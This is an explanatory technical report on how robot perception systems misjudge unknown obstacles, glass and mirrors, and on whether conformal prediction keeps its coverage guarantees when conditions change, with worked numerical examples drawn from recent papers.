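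Mask2Anomaly, which trains Mask2Former to separate known masks from auxiliary objects, has an average pixel precision of 93.2 per cent on RoadObstacle21, but its object score on the same track in OoDIS was 28.4 per cent. The OoDIS version adds 85 images from difficult conditions, but much of the difference is probably due to its stricter requirement for separate, accurate outlines. When the task was to draw boxes instead of outlines, even UGainS scored only 16.8 per cent. Nekrasov and colleagues conclude that the best methods they tested miss most of the objects.

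A robot does not always need such precise outlines. It can brake for a flock of sheep after detecting only that something is in the way, but to steer around a single animal or predict where it will go, it has to locate that animal separately.

### Small obstacles, darkness and snow

In a camera image, an object 40 metres away covers about a quarter of the pixels it covers at 20 metres, but a fast vehicle has to react while the object is still far away. All the methods that Chan and colleagues tested did worse on small obstacles, and they often failed to flag even one pixel of the smallest ones.

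The benchmark discards flagged regions smaller than 50 pixels, so a flagged region's overlap with an 18-pixel obstacle can be at most 18/50, or 0.36. Such an obstacle can count as found at the loosest matching threshold but not at 0.5. Shoeb and colleagues object that this rule understates the performance of methods that pick out fine detail. However, removing it mostly adds false alarms. At a matching threshold of 0.5, softmax confidence finds one more obstacle without the rule, while its false regions rise from 1,503 to 9,624. For the network trained with auxiliary images, false regions rise from 158 to 758 and the number of obstacles found stays the same.

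The main results for RoadObstacle21 also leave out night scenes and snowstorms. Chan and colleagues put these scenes in an extra set of 85 images because they differ so much from the training data. The table gives average precision under several conditions.

| Condition | Maximum softmax | Entropy after auxiliary training |
|---|---|---|
| Gravel road | 39.5% | 98.6% |
| Grey asphalt | 43.4% | 94.8% |
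| Sun reflecting off a wet road | 2.1% | 43.2% |
| Night | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| Snowstorm | 1.6% | 30.5% |

Auxiliary training helped in every condition, but its average precision at night was about the same as plain softmax's on dry grey asphalt by day. Differences in obstacle size between the groups may explain part of this gap. Wet or snowy roads can also look unusual enough to trigger false alarms. Training on COCO photographs teaches a network to be uncertain about unfamiliar objects but does not familiarize it with roads in snowstorms.

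No change to the training can help a network find an obstacle that the camera barely records. Chan and colleagues also tested the methods on a dataset from India designed for using both laser scanners and cameras. Its images are dim and blurred, and its obstacles are very small. Softmax confidence found 7 of the 1,203 obstacles, and the network trained with auxiliary images found 44.

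## Why are depth estimates confidently wrong on glass, mirrors and blank walls?

Depth estimates go wrong on glass and mirrors because the light that reaches the camera comes from something at a different distance. Through a clean glass door, the camera records the corridor behind it, and in a mirror, it records a room that appears to lie behind the wall. The evidence for the wrong distance can be sharp and consistent, so the reported uncertainty can stay low. A blank wall instead gives some methods almost no evidence of its distance.

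### Three ways to estimate depth

Stereo systems use two cameras side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one, and its distance is

Z = f · B / s

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the cameras and s the shift in pixels. With a focal length of 700 pixels and cameras 10 centimetres apart, an object at 2 metres shifts by 35 pixels and one at 6 metres by about 12.

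Software finds the shift by comparing a small patch of one image with patches along the same row of the other. On a blank wall all the patches look alike, so many shifts match equally well, and the one the software picks depends on noise or on a rule that favours smooth surfaces. The software can detect this problem because no match stands out. It gets no such warning with a mirror, because the reflected objects have plenty of detail and their positions in the two images are consistent with a single false distance.

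Active sensors send out their own light. Some measure how long it takes to return, and others project an infrared pattern that gives stereo cameras something to match even on a blank wall. Glass lets much of this light through or reflects it away, so the sensor reports either the distance to whatever is behind it or nothing. *When Depth Lies* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that a sensor facing a mirror measures the whole path the light takes via the mirror. If the mirror hangs 2 metres from the corridor robot and a nurse stands 3 metres from the mirror, she appears to be 5 metres away, behind the wall.

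A single-image network relies only on learned cues, such as the point where an object meets the floor. It can often estimate the distance to a blank wall from the wall's edges, but not when the wall fills the picture. It can also learn to recognise glass by a frame, a handle or a faint reflection, if its training labels give the distance to the glass.

| Surface | Stereo cameras | Single-image network | Active sensor |
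|---|---|---|---|
| Clean glass | Distance of the background | Glass or background, depending on training | Distance of the background, or no reading |
| Mirror | Distance of the reflected scene | Mirror or reflected scene, depending on training | Length of the path via the mirror, or no reading |
| Blank wall | Gap or guess | Estimate from the wall's edges | Usually correct |

Sometimes a single image isn't enough to determine depth, because two different scenes can produce the same picture. No amount of training on single images will teach a model to distinguish them. Yin and colleagues left out photographs filled entirely by a reflection because even human annotators could not tell the reflected scene from a real one.

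A false depth reading can also cause errors in the software that uses it. Yin and colleagues tested ten vision-language models on 1,011 photographs of mirrors, glass, water and other reflective surfaces, each with a depth map. Among other things, they asked the models whether moving in a given direction risked a collision. Adding the depth map made the collision answers much worse, even though the researchers had marked the outline of each reflective surface for the models.

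### How a network learns the wrong distance with a small spread

A network that predicts a distance μ and a standard deviation σ is predicting a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve of possible distances. Training tries to make this curve high at the labelled distance d, by minimising the negative logarithm of its height:

Gaussian loss = (d − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ + constant

This is the penalty that Kendall and Gal used, with σ² as the variance. Some networks use a Laplace curve instead, which has a sharper peak and a width b:

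Laplace loss = |d − μ| / b + log 2b

For a group of pixels that look alike to the network, the losses are lowest when

σ² = average of (d − μ)²

b = average of |d − μ|

Both spreads match the typical training error, which is measured against the label d. The true distance does not appear in either formula.

*OptiGeo* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that depth labels from real sensors can give glass the distance of the background behind it or leave out transparent objects altogether. Standard cleaning often keeps these labels because they are neither missing nor obviously out of place. About 70 per cent of the paper's own 9 million training images come from real recordings, so much of its training data depends on such sensors.

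Suppose a glass door stands 2 metres in front of the corridor robot, and the wall behind the door is 6 metres from the robot. The depth camera that supplied the training labels measured the background through every similar door, to within about 0.1 metres, so the network predicts 6 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. A planner that subtracts three standard deviations for safety still treats 5.7 metres as free space, and the last 3.7 metres of that are behind the glass.

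The network has learned its labels correctly, but its error is 40 times its stated standard deviation. The three-sigma margin would reach the door only if the standard deviation were at least 1.33 metres. Multiplying every predicted standard deviation by 13.3 would achieve that, but the robot would then treat the last 4 metres before an ordinary wall as blocked. The members of an ensemble trained on the same labels would probably all predict 6 metres.

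A few correct labels don't solve the problem. If 5 per cent of the labels gave the door's distance and the rest gave the wall's, a network trained with the Gaussian loss would predict 5.8 metres with a standard deviation of 0.87 metres, ignoring sensor noise. Subtracting three standard deviations leaves 3.2 metres of supposed free space. The Laplace loss favours the median, so a network trained with it would predict 6 metres with a width of 0.2 metres. Its standard deviation is √2 times the width, or 0.28 metres, so subtracting three standard deviations leaves 5.2 metres.

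### Correcting the labels

Liu and colleagues replaced the sensor labels with depth maps from a large "teacher" network, which they trained only on computer-generated scenes, where the distance of every surface is known. For each real image, they scaled and shifted the teacher's depth map to fit the sensor's readings, discarded the pixels where the two disagreed most, and repeated the fit. They used the adjusted map as the new label for the whole image.

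This works if the sensor is right about most of the picture. If a glass door fills most of the picture, most of the readings may come from the background, and the fit could discard the correct pixels instead of the wrong ones. The teacher must also recognise the glass.

Liu and colleagues used a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2 Air, to test a small network trained on the corrected labels and about 7,000 newly rendered images. The robot had to reach a goal past transparent obstacles that were absent from its map. It succeeded without a collision or human help in 6 of 60 trials with an ordinary depth camera and in 47 of 60 with the network. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the corrected labels, because it compares a network with a sensor. Liu and colleagues warn that the network may fail on large glass doors and windows that offer few visual cues, although one of their examples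 shows it estimating a glass door's depth correctly.

### How large are the errors on transparent objects?

In *SeeClear*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) compared depth errors on transparent objects with errors elsewhere in the same images. They tested Depth Anything V3 and MoGe-2, two large networks that estimate depth from a single image, on the real photographs in ClearGrasp, a dataset of transparent objects with measured depth. Neither network received extra training on these photographs. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true distance, and the share of pixels whose estimate was within about 5 per cent of that distance.

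| Measure | Depth Anything V3 | MoGe-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on transparent objects | 3.8% | 10.1% |
| Error on the rest of the image | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Error on the whole image | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Within 5%, transparent objects | 75.8% | 17.8% |
| Within 5%, rest of the image | 89.9% | 92.6% |

MoGe-2 has the lower error on whole images but a much higher error on the transparent objects. A robotics team that chose a network by its whole-image score would choose the one that did worse on glass. Liu and colleagues tested VGGT, a network with 1.2 billion parameters that can combine several views, on the same dataset. Its whole-image error was also 2.0 per cent, but its error on transparent objects could still be much higher.

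For Depth Anything V3, the size of the gap depends on the measure. Its root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, was 24 millimetres on transparent objects and 39 millimetres elsewhere, so it made some large errors on ordinary surfaces too.

These figures probably understate how large the error could be at a glass door. MoGe-2's average error on transparent objects was only 53 millimetres, but a small object on a table usually has its background just behind it, while the background behind a door may be several metres away. The researchers also scaled and shifted relative depth maps to fit the true depth before scoring them, which a robot cannot do without the true depth.

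Wen and Deng (2026) explain in *SeeGroup* that people who build real benchmarks typically measure the true depth of transparent surfaces such as glass by coating them to make them matt and then scanning them with ordinary sensors. This is too slow to produce enough training data.

SeeClear alters the input image and leaves the depth network unchanged. One network finds the transparent object, and an image generator repaints it as a solid object of the same shape. The depth network then processes the result. This lowered the error of MoGe-2 on transparent objects from 10.1 to 4.3 per cent, and that of Depth Anything V3 from 3.8 to 3.3 per cent. Filling the object with flat colours instead of shading it raised the error of Depth Anything V3 to 5.3 per cent. If the first network misses a glass door, the depth network receives the original image.

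### Is the predicted uncertainty high where the error is high?

Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *UA-Depth*, tested this for robots that pick up transparent and shiny objects. Their network takes a colour image and a depth camera's readings, corrects the depth in five steps and produces an uncertainty value U for each pixel. The training loss for U is

0.5 · E / U² + 0.2 · log U

where E measures the error in depth and in the way depth changes between neighbouring pixels. The loss is lowest when U = √(5E), so an error four times as large only doubles U. Cao and colleagues state that U is not a calibrated standard deviation. A planner therefore can't subtract three times U from a distance, but it can use U to rank pixels.

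To test how well uncertainty ranked pixels by error, the researchers removed pixels from most to least uncertain and tracked the average error of the rest. They compared the resulting curve with the best possible one, obtained by removing pixels from largest to smallest true error. The area between the curves is zero for a perfect ranking. On the objects in three datasets absent from training, two of them rich in transparent or reflective surfaces, the area was about 3 per cent of the average error. By this measure, uncertainty was generally high where the error was high.

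When E was the squared error, as in the Gaussian loss, the network's depth estimates were slightly more accurate, but its uncertainty ranked pixels hardly better than chance. Cao and colleagues attribute the poor ranking to a few very large errors at object edges, which dominated training. Another possible cause is their minimum of 0.1 for U. With squared errors in metres, the best U falls below that minimum for any error under about 4.5 centimetres. Typical errors on those images were around 5 millimetres, so most pixels could have ended up with the same U.

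Averages over whole objects can also hide the pixels where the depth camera was wrong but gave a plausible reading. These pixels are difficult because UA-Depth's starting value for U is the difference between the camera's reading and a single-image network's estimate, divided by that estimate. If the camera reads 6 metres at the glass door and the network estimates 2, the starting value is 2. If both give 6 metres, it is zero. Where the camera has no reading, the starting value is 1, so UA-Depth initially treats a missing reading as more uncertain than a false distance on which both agree. Later steps can change U from this starting value.

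The clearest failure occurred on GraspNet-Trans, a simulated dataset with transparent objects. UA-Depth uses its uncertainty to decide how much weight to give the image and the depth readings at each step. With this feedback, it ranked best overall across eight datasets, but on GraspNet-Trans its average error was 7.0 per cent, compared with 5.5 per cent when a constant replaced the uncertainty. Biased sensor readings accounted for 77.5 per cent of the difference, and the feedback helped where the readings were reliable. These results show that the uncertainty was a poor guide to correcting the biased pixels, but they measure depth error, so they don't prove that the uncertainty was low there.

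Cao and colleagues list this weakness among the method's limitations. They also rescaled U using familiar data and tested that scale on the eight new datasets. Uncertainty then matched error better on seven and worse on GraspNet-Trans.

Using the uncertainty did not clearly help a real robot arm grasp objects. The arm tried to pick up objects, many of them transparent or reflective, from 20 cluttered scenes. Its average success rate per attempt was 54 per cent with raw depth readings and 77 per cent with UA-Depth's corrected depth. When the software also favoured grasps at points with low uncertainty, the rate was 70 per cent, though the drop could be due to chance. In one failure, the software chose an unstable grasp on an off-centre part of an object where the uncertainty was low. Depth may be accurate at a point that is a bad place to grip.

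### More than one depth per pixel

A pixel on a glass door can have two correct depths, that of the glass and that of the wall behind it. A robot may need both, the first to avoid hitting the glass and the second to plan a route through the door. A network that reports one depth per pixel can give only one of them, and Cao and colleagues found that this can make predictions unstable around the edges of stacked transparent objects.

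Multi-layer depth estimation reports every visible surface along the line of sight. Wen and Deng represent these surfaces as separate peaks on one curve. Each peak is a Laplace curve with its own centre and width, and the height of the combined curve at any distance is that of the tallest peak there. Training adds up the following loss over all the true surface distances d_i:

loss = −Σ_i log (height of the curve at d_i)

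In the earlier glass door example, the true distances are 2 metres to the door, counting its thin pane as one surface, and 6 metres to the wall. A single peak at 6 metres with a width of 0.1 metres has a loss of −1.6 for the wall and 38.4 for the door, a total of 36.8. A single peak at 4 metres with a width of 2 metres has a total loss of 4.8, but there is no surface at 4 metres. Two narrow peaks, at 2 and 6 metres, have a total loss of −3.2. The loss therefore rewards the network for reporting both surfaces, and a second term penalises peaks far from any true surface.

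Wen and Deng trained their network on 14,800 computer-generated images, whose labels include every layer. They tested it on LayeredDepth, a set of 1,500 real photographs in which annotators marked which points are nearer than others. The network put four points in the right order 70.1 per cent of the time, compared with 61.3 per cent for the best earlier method. For pairs of points, both methods scored about 82.6 per cent. Even on the first visible surface, which matters most for avoiding collisions, the new network got the order of about one pair in eight wrong.

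The test checks only the order of surfaces, so a network could pass by ranking the door in front of the wall while still placing the door at 4 metres instead of 2. If the network misses the pane entirely, it reports a single narrow peak at 6 metres, and the robot gets no warning that the door is there.

### Declining to give a distance

No depth network can reliably detect a pane that leaves no trace in the image. Suppose a robot is 2 metres from a doorway, and one in 20 doorways that look exactly like it contains clean glass. A single-image network can at best assign a 5 per cent chance to a surface at 2 metres. If the robot's risk of hitting glass must be no more than one in a thousand, it should treat the doorway as unknown. It could then approach slowly or check with an ultrasonic sensor, whose sound pulses bounce off glass.

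With this caution, the robot would stop or slow down for 19 open doorways for every glass door. The rule also needs the probability that there is glass, which neither a standard deviation around 6 metres nor Wen and Deng's method provides. Their method can widen a peak where the evidence is weak, but each separate peak represents about one whole surface, so it can't directly express a 5 per cent chance of a surface. A network could learn that probability from examples of similar doorways, but only if their labels record the glass. If the labels came from a sensor that measured through the glass, the network would learn a probability close to zero.

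## Does conformal prediction give a guarantee that survives a change of conditions?

Conformal prediction turns a network's output into a set of labels or a range of values that contains the truth with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. This guarantee is proven for any network, however badly calibrated, but it holds only on average over new images, and it assumes that they come from the same conditions as the images used to set it up. When conditions change, coverage (the probability that the set or range contains the truth) can fall far below the target. The known repairs need information that a robot often lacks.

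### From held-out errors to a prediction set

Split conformal prediction, the most common version for large networks, needs a trained network and n labelled examples that played no part in its training. Engineers choose a score that measures how badly an answer fits the network's output. For a distance, the score can be the absolute error. They calculate the score of the true answer for every held-out example and sort the results. For a permitted miss rate α, the threshold q is the k-th smallest score, where

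k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The prediction set for a new image contains every answer with a score of at most q.

Suppose the corridor robot's engineers have 99 held-out images and want 90 per cent coverage. Then k = (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.4 metres, every interval is the predicted distance plus or minus 0.4 metres. When the network predicts that a wall is 4 metres away, the interval runs from 3.6 to 4.4 metres.

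The formula uses n + 1 because the new image counts as one more example. With ten held-out images, 11 × 0.9 = 9.9, which rounds up to k = 10. The ninth smallest error would give coverage of only 9/11, or 82 per cent. With eight images, k is 9, but there is no ninth error, so the interval is infinite. A target of 99.9 per cent needs at least 999 examples for a finite interval.

For class labels, a simple score is one minus the probability the network assigns to the class. If q is 0.95, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.05. If the image shows a nurse and the network assigns 0.991 to "curtain" and 0.007 to "person", the set contains only "curtain". This mistake can be one of the 10 per cent that the theorem allows, and nothing about the set shows that it is wrong.

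### Why the theorem holds

According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), the set contains the truth with probability at least 1 − α if the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. Independent examples from the same conditions are exchangeable.

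The proof uses only the ranks of the errors, not their sizes. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains that, because the examples are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when it is grouped with the 99 old ones. The interval contains the truth when the new error is no larger than the 90th smallest old error. That happens when its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90/100. A poor network therefore gets wide intervals with the same coverage as a good one.

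The 90 per cent coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. A team has only one set, and the coverage it gives could be somewhat higher or lower. Yang and Pavone (2023), in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*, give the distribution of this coverage. Its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points with 99 calibration examples and 2 points with 200.

### An average over all scenes

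Suppose 2 per cent of a robot's scenes contain glass and its distance interval misses the true distance in all of them. If coverage is 91.8 per cent in the other scenes, overall coverage is 0.98 × 91.8, or about 90 per cent. The interval meets a 90 per cent target even though it is wrong every time the robot approaches a glass door.

This average is called marginal coverage. Conditional coverage would require 90 per cent coverage for each particular input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates a proof by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that no useful method can achieve this without assumptions about the data. When inputs vary continuously, a method that achieved it for every possible distribution would have to produce intervals of infinite average length at almost every input. This is because a finite sample cannot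 rule out a sudden change in behaviour at an untested input.

Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, 90 per cent coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. One crude solution is to reduce the overall miss rate to αδ, where α is the 10 per cent miss rate allowed within each group. For groups of 2 per cent, the overall miss rate is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, or 99.8 per cent coverage. They prove that no method without assumptions can produce much shorter intervals than this solution does. If the errors at glass doors are 4 metres, the robot would need intervals of at least plus or minus 4 metres in every scene, including those with ordinary walls.

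Engineers can do better for groups that they define in advance. *Distribution-Free Prediction Bands for Multivariate Functional Time Series* (2021) notes that calculating a separate threshold within each group guarantees coverage in that group. The robot must know which group a new scene belongs to. A building map that marks glass doors would provide this information, but a camera that cannot detect the glass would not. The calibration labels must also give the distance to the glass, not the wall behind it, because the guarantee applies to the labelled distance.

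Kasa and Taylor (2023), in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, measured coverage by class on PlantNet-300k, a collection of plant photographs in which 80 per cent of the classes have only 11 per cent of the images. Overall coverage was 90 per cent for every combination of three networks and three scores, but between 43 and 74 per cent of classes fell below the target.

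Some of those shortfalls must be due to chance. If the test images are distributed like the whole collection, each rare class has about four, and its coverage falls below 90 per cent if the prediction set omits the true label for even one. That would happen in about a third of such classes even if their true coverage were 90 per cent. But small samples do not bias coverage averaged over classes, and that average was only 46 to 74 per cent, so the rare classes did have poor coverage.

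### Railway signals

In *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023), Andéol, Fel and colleagues applied the method to boxes around railway signals, using 3,414 images they labelled from videos of 41 French railway lines. In one version, the score is the greatest distance in pixels by which the true box extends beyond any side of the predicted one. Moving all four sides outward by the threshold should enclose the whole signal in 90 per cent of cases. Measured coverage was between 92 and 100 per cent across five detectors and four kinds of margin.

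That figure covers only signals that the detector found, because a missed signal has no box to enlarge. Andéol and colleagues therefore tested a second guarantee, for whole images, using conformal risk control. This version limits an average loss instead of a miss rate. Here, the loss L for an image is the share of its signals that the enlarged boxes do not fully cover, so a missed signal counts. The margin is the smallest one for which

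(sum of L over the n calibration images + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The table shows how much each version enlarged the boxes on average, measured as the square root of the increase in area. The margin is a fixed number of pixels in both columns.

| Detector | Detected signals only | All signals in the image |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m | 1.35 | Impossible |
| DETR | 1.81 | Impossible |
| DiffusionDet | 1.53 | 3.22 |
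| YOLOv5m, trained further on signals | 1.33 | 13.06 |
| DETR, trained further on signals | 1.61 | 3.36 |

No margin met the 10 per cent target for two of the detectors. Suppose a detector returns no box in 200 of 1,914 calibration images that each contain one signal. Those images have a loss of 1 whatever the margin, so the left side of the formula is at least 201/1,915, or 10.5 per cent, and no margin can meet the target. This result is useful because engineers can learn from it before deployment that the detector misses too many signals.

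The version for detected signals can give the opposite impression. The further-trained YOLOv5m needed the smallest margins under this version, but very large ones when missed signals counted. Andéol and colleagues explain that it returned few boxes, but accurate ones. Their images may also understate the number of missed signals, because they chose video frames by running a detector with a low threshold. A signal that this detector missed would enter the data only if the same frame contained something it detected.

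*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that also uses the calibration data to choose the detector's confidence cut-off. The method sets the cut-off first, then the margins and the sets of class labels, with one limit on the combined error. It still needs the detector to have produced enough boxes.

### The position of an object

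Yang and Pavone used conformal prediction to estimate an object's pose, meaning its position and orientation, which a robot arm needs for grasping. A network first locates several known points on the object, such as a toy duck's beak, and gives a probability for each pixel. One of their scores for a point is

score = peak probability × distance in pixels from the peak to the true point

The score for the whole image is the highest score among the object's points. The method draws a circle around each predicted point, with a radius of q divided by the peak probability. If q is 8, a peak of 0.8 gives a radius of 10 pixels and a peak of 0.1 gives 80 pixels. A confidently wrong point therefore gets a small circle in the wrong place. But such errors have high scores during calibration, so if they are common, q grows and every circle becomes larger.

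The circles limit which poses are possible. At a 90 per cent target, the resulting set of poses contained the true pose in about 90 per cent of images for each of eight objects, usually within 5 percentage points. The 200 calibration images were also among the 1,214 test images, so the test was not fully independent. Some pose sets were too large to be useful because they allowed the object to face any direction.

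The method starts from a box around the object, which came from the correct labels in half of the tested versions and from a Faster R-CNN detector in the other half. If the detector misses the object, there are no points to draw circles around.

### Obstacles between a robot and its goal

In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) addressed missed obstacles more directly. They used 400 simulated rooms, each with one to five chairs, and ran a detector from 2,000 positions. A room's score is the smallest distance by which all the predicted boxes must grow on every side so that, at every position, they enclose every visible chair. If one chair has no box, a neighbouring box must grow until it covers that chair too, which makes the score very large.

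For a permitted failure rate of 15 per cent, the boxes had to grow by about 0.75 metres on each side, which would turn a chair 0.5 metres wide into an obstacle 2 metres wide. The robot avoids much of this caution by treating a place as occupied only if it lies inside the enlarged boxes in every view. But a false gap in a single view then marks the place as free for the rest of the run, so the guarantee has to hold for every position at once.

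In 100 new simulated rooms, the robot using the full method mistook part of an obstacle for free space in 0 to 2 per cent of trials, depending on the planner's settings. When the researchers instead calibrated on errors averaged over positions, boxes grew by only 0.05 metres and the rate was 54 to 64 per cent. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the robot's changing viewpoint, because even with a steady 15 per cent chance of error per view, 80 per cent of runs with ten independent views would contain an error. On a real four-legged robot, the full method was safe in 90 per cent of 30 room layouts, while the averaged version hit a chair in half of them.

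The guarantee holds when the robot's route changes because calibration covered the worst sampled position in each room. It does not extend to a different kind of room, because Dixit and colleagues assume that new rooms come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms. They also assume that obstacles stay still. The guarantee covers only obstacles in view, so the planner must avoid space that the robot has not yet seen.

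### What a change of conditions does to coverage

Once conditions change, the new error is no longer equally likely to have any rank. In the example with 99 images, suppose fog doubles every distance error while the interval stays at plus or minus 0.4 metres. Coverage then equals the share of errors that were below 0.2 metres in clear air. If that share was 60 per cent, coverage falls from 90 to 60 per cent, but the robot still receives intervals of the same width.

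Kasa and Taylor set thresholds on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested them on changed versions of the dataset. Coverage fell below the target for all three families of networks, even on ImageNetV2, whose creators had tried to match the original collection. In one experiment with a 99 per cent target, coverage on ImageNetV2 was 97 per cent, so the miss rate was three times the intended 1 per cent. The average set grew from 32 to 51 labels, so the sets reflected some of the added uncertainty but not enough. Larger models generally lost less coverage.

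Severe corruption can almost eliminate coverage. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) reports results for thresholds set on clean ImageNet images. The last column below follows from the other two, since an empty set cannot contain the right class.

| Corruption | Set contains the right class | Empty set | Set has only wrong classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, medium | 84.1% | 6.3% | 9.6% |
| Brightness, strongest | 74.6% | 10.3% | 15.1% |
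| Contrast, medium | 60.0% | 17.1% | 22.9% |
| Contrast, strongest | 5.3% | 75.7% | 19.0% |

A robot can treat an empty set as an alarm. With a threshold on class probability, the set is empty when no class reaches the threshold, so this alarm works like an ordinary confidence-based monitor. It would have caught most of the failures at the strongest change in contrast, but 78 per cent of the non-empty sets contained only wrong classes. At the weaker changes, the alarm would have missed more than half of the failures. Some of the sets it missed had several labels, which could also trigger an alarm, but the reported averages do not show how many of them did.

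The choice of score determines whether a shift reduces coverage or makes the sets larger. A common score, APS, adds classes from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a threshold, and a variant called RAPS also penalises large sets. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (2024) found that APS kept its coverage better on changed images by including many more classes, while RAPS lost coverage because its penalty prevented such large sets. A planner can do little with a set of dozens of labels, even though it may contain the true one.

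### Reweighting the calibration examples

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) distinguishes methods that reweight the calibration data using knowledge of the change from methods that react to errors afterwards. Tibshirani and co-authors proposed the main reweighting method in 2019. It weights each calibration example by how common its input x is in the new conditions relative to calibration:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_calibration(x)

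The new example gets a weight too, and its unknown error counts as infinite. The threshold is then the smallest error for which the examples with errors at or below it hold at least 90 per cent of the total weight.

Suppose 9 of the 99 calibration images are foggy, matching the true share, and half of the new images will be. Each foggy image gets a weight of 0.5 / (9/99) = 5.5, and each clear one gets 0.55, so the calibration weights add up to 99. A new foggy image brings the total to 104.5, and 90 per cent coverage requires 94.05 of that. If the foggy images have the largest errors, leaving out the worst one leaves only 93.5, so the threshold has to be the error on that image. If only 4 of the 99 were foggy, again matching the true share, each would weigh about 12.4. The required weight would then be 100.2, more than the calibration images have, and the interval would be infinite.

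The method assumes that the mix of inputs can change but the distribution of answers for each input stays the same. It also assumes that every kind of new input could have appeared during calibration. If fog could not have appeared, reweighting the calibration data cannot account for it. Engineers also have to know the ratio of each input's probability under the new conditions to its probability during calibration. *Conformal Policy Control* states that the use of these methods has been held back because such quantities are difficult to calculate for high-dimensional data, and an image has millions of pixel values.

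Rina Barber and co-authors took another approach in 2023, choosing the weights in advance, for example by giving recent frames more weight. Their theorem doesn't require exchangeability, but its guarantee has the form

coverage ≥ 1 − α − penalty

The penalty is a weighted average of how much the distribution of the errors would change if the new example swapped places with each calibration example. It is zero for exchangeable data. If it is 0.3, a 90 per cent target guarantees only 60 per cent coverage. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) gives a guarantee of the same general form. Such bounds are informative when engineers can put an upper limit on the change, for example because conditions drift slowly, but they cannot calculate the penalty for fog they have never recorded.

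### Correcting the threshold after each mistake

Gibbs and Candès proposed an online method in 2021 that needs no description of the change. After each prediction, the robot learns the truth and adjusts its working miss rate α_t:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − miss_t)

Here, miss_t is 1 if the set missed the truth and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. Each success raises it by 0.0005. Adding up the changes over T steps gives

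average miss rate = α + (α_1 − α_{T+1}) / (γT)

If α_t drops below zero, the method returns an infinite interval, which cannot miss, so α_t rises. If α_t exceeds 1, the interval is empty and α_t falls. Because α_t stays within a limited range, the last term shrinks over time and the average miss rate approaches 10 per cent, however conditions change.

The average can take a long time to settle. With these settings, the theorem allows a deviation of up to 18 percentage points after 1,000 frames and just under 1 point after 20,000 frames, or about half an hour at 10 frames a second. Errors can also come in clusters. If a car at 50 kilometres an hour enters fog and every interval starts to miss, α_t falls from 0.1 to below zero after 23 frames, during which the car travels about 32 metres.

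*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) found that, on corrupted ImageNet images, two newer online methods stayed closest to a 90 per cent target over windows of 100 images, under both sudden and gradual changes. The methods were given the correct label after every prediction. A robot sometimes gets similar feedback, for example when it predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second and then measures her position. But if it never detected the pedestrian, it has no such measurement to correct the error, and if it misses a glass door, it may find out only when it hits the door.

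Some methods try to adapt to new conditions without labels. *Adapting Prediction Sets to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (2024) enlarges the sets when the network's uncertainty on new images rises. It nearly always restored the desired coverage under mild corruption and often did so under severe corruption, with much smaller sets than methods that used the labels. The correction depends on the network becoming less certain, so images on which the network is confidently wrong would not trigger it. Another method, in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026), reached its target coverage on drawings and other renderings of ImageNet classes, but only with very large sets.

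### Correlated frames and the robot's own actions

Conditions can also change because the robot acts on its predictions. A robot that enlarges obstacles takes a different route, sees them from new angles and so makes errors that its calibration data did not include. Dixit and colleagues avoid this problem by covering all sampled positions in advance. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) instead uses repeated recalibration for groups of agents that react to one another, and reports that this achieves the desired coverage. The paper studies how agents interact, not perception, and its method has not yet been tested on physical robots.

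Ordinary video breaks the exchangeability assumption even when nothing else changes, because neighbouring frames are much more alike than distant ones. Yang and Pavone could rely on exchangeability because their dataset's creators took at most one image from each of many evenly spaced viewpoints.

When a robot records continuously, a whole run can be treated as one calibration example. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calibrates a failure detector this way because the steps within a run are correlated. The guarantee holds if new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. The drawback is that 99 runs of 1,000 frames provide 99 examples, not 99,000.

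*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses a similar method for a two-armed robot. It smooths an anomaly score over 50 time steps, takes the highest value in each run and sets the threshold using only normal runs. In theory, this limits the share of normal runs that cause a false alarm. According to the paper, the limit does not strictly hold in deployment, because data are correlated over time and can change with worn hardware, drifting sensors or a different operator. Even if it held, it would not limit the share of failures that go undetected, because the calibration data contain no failures.

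## Can an attack fool a perception network and its uncertainty estimate together?

An attack can fool both. In digital tests, attackers who took the uncertainty estimate into account have produced wrong answers with low estimated uncertainty. Others have made networks more confident in their mistakes than in their correct answers, without changing any answer. In physical tests, attacks have made detectors miss people and traffic signs, so a confidence-based monitor has no detection to score.

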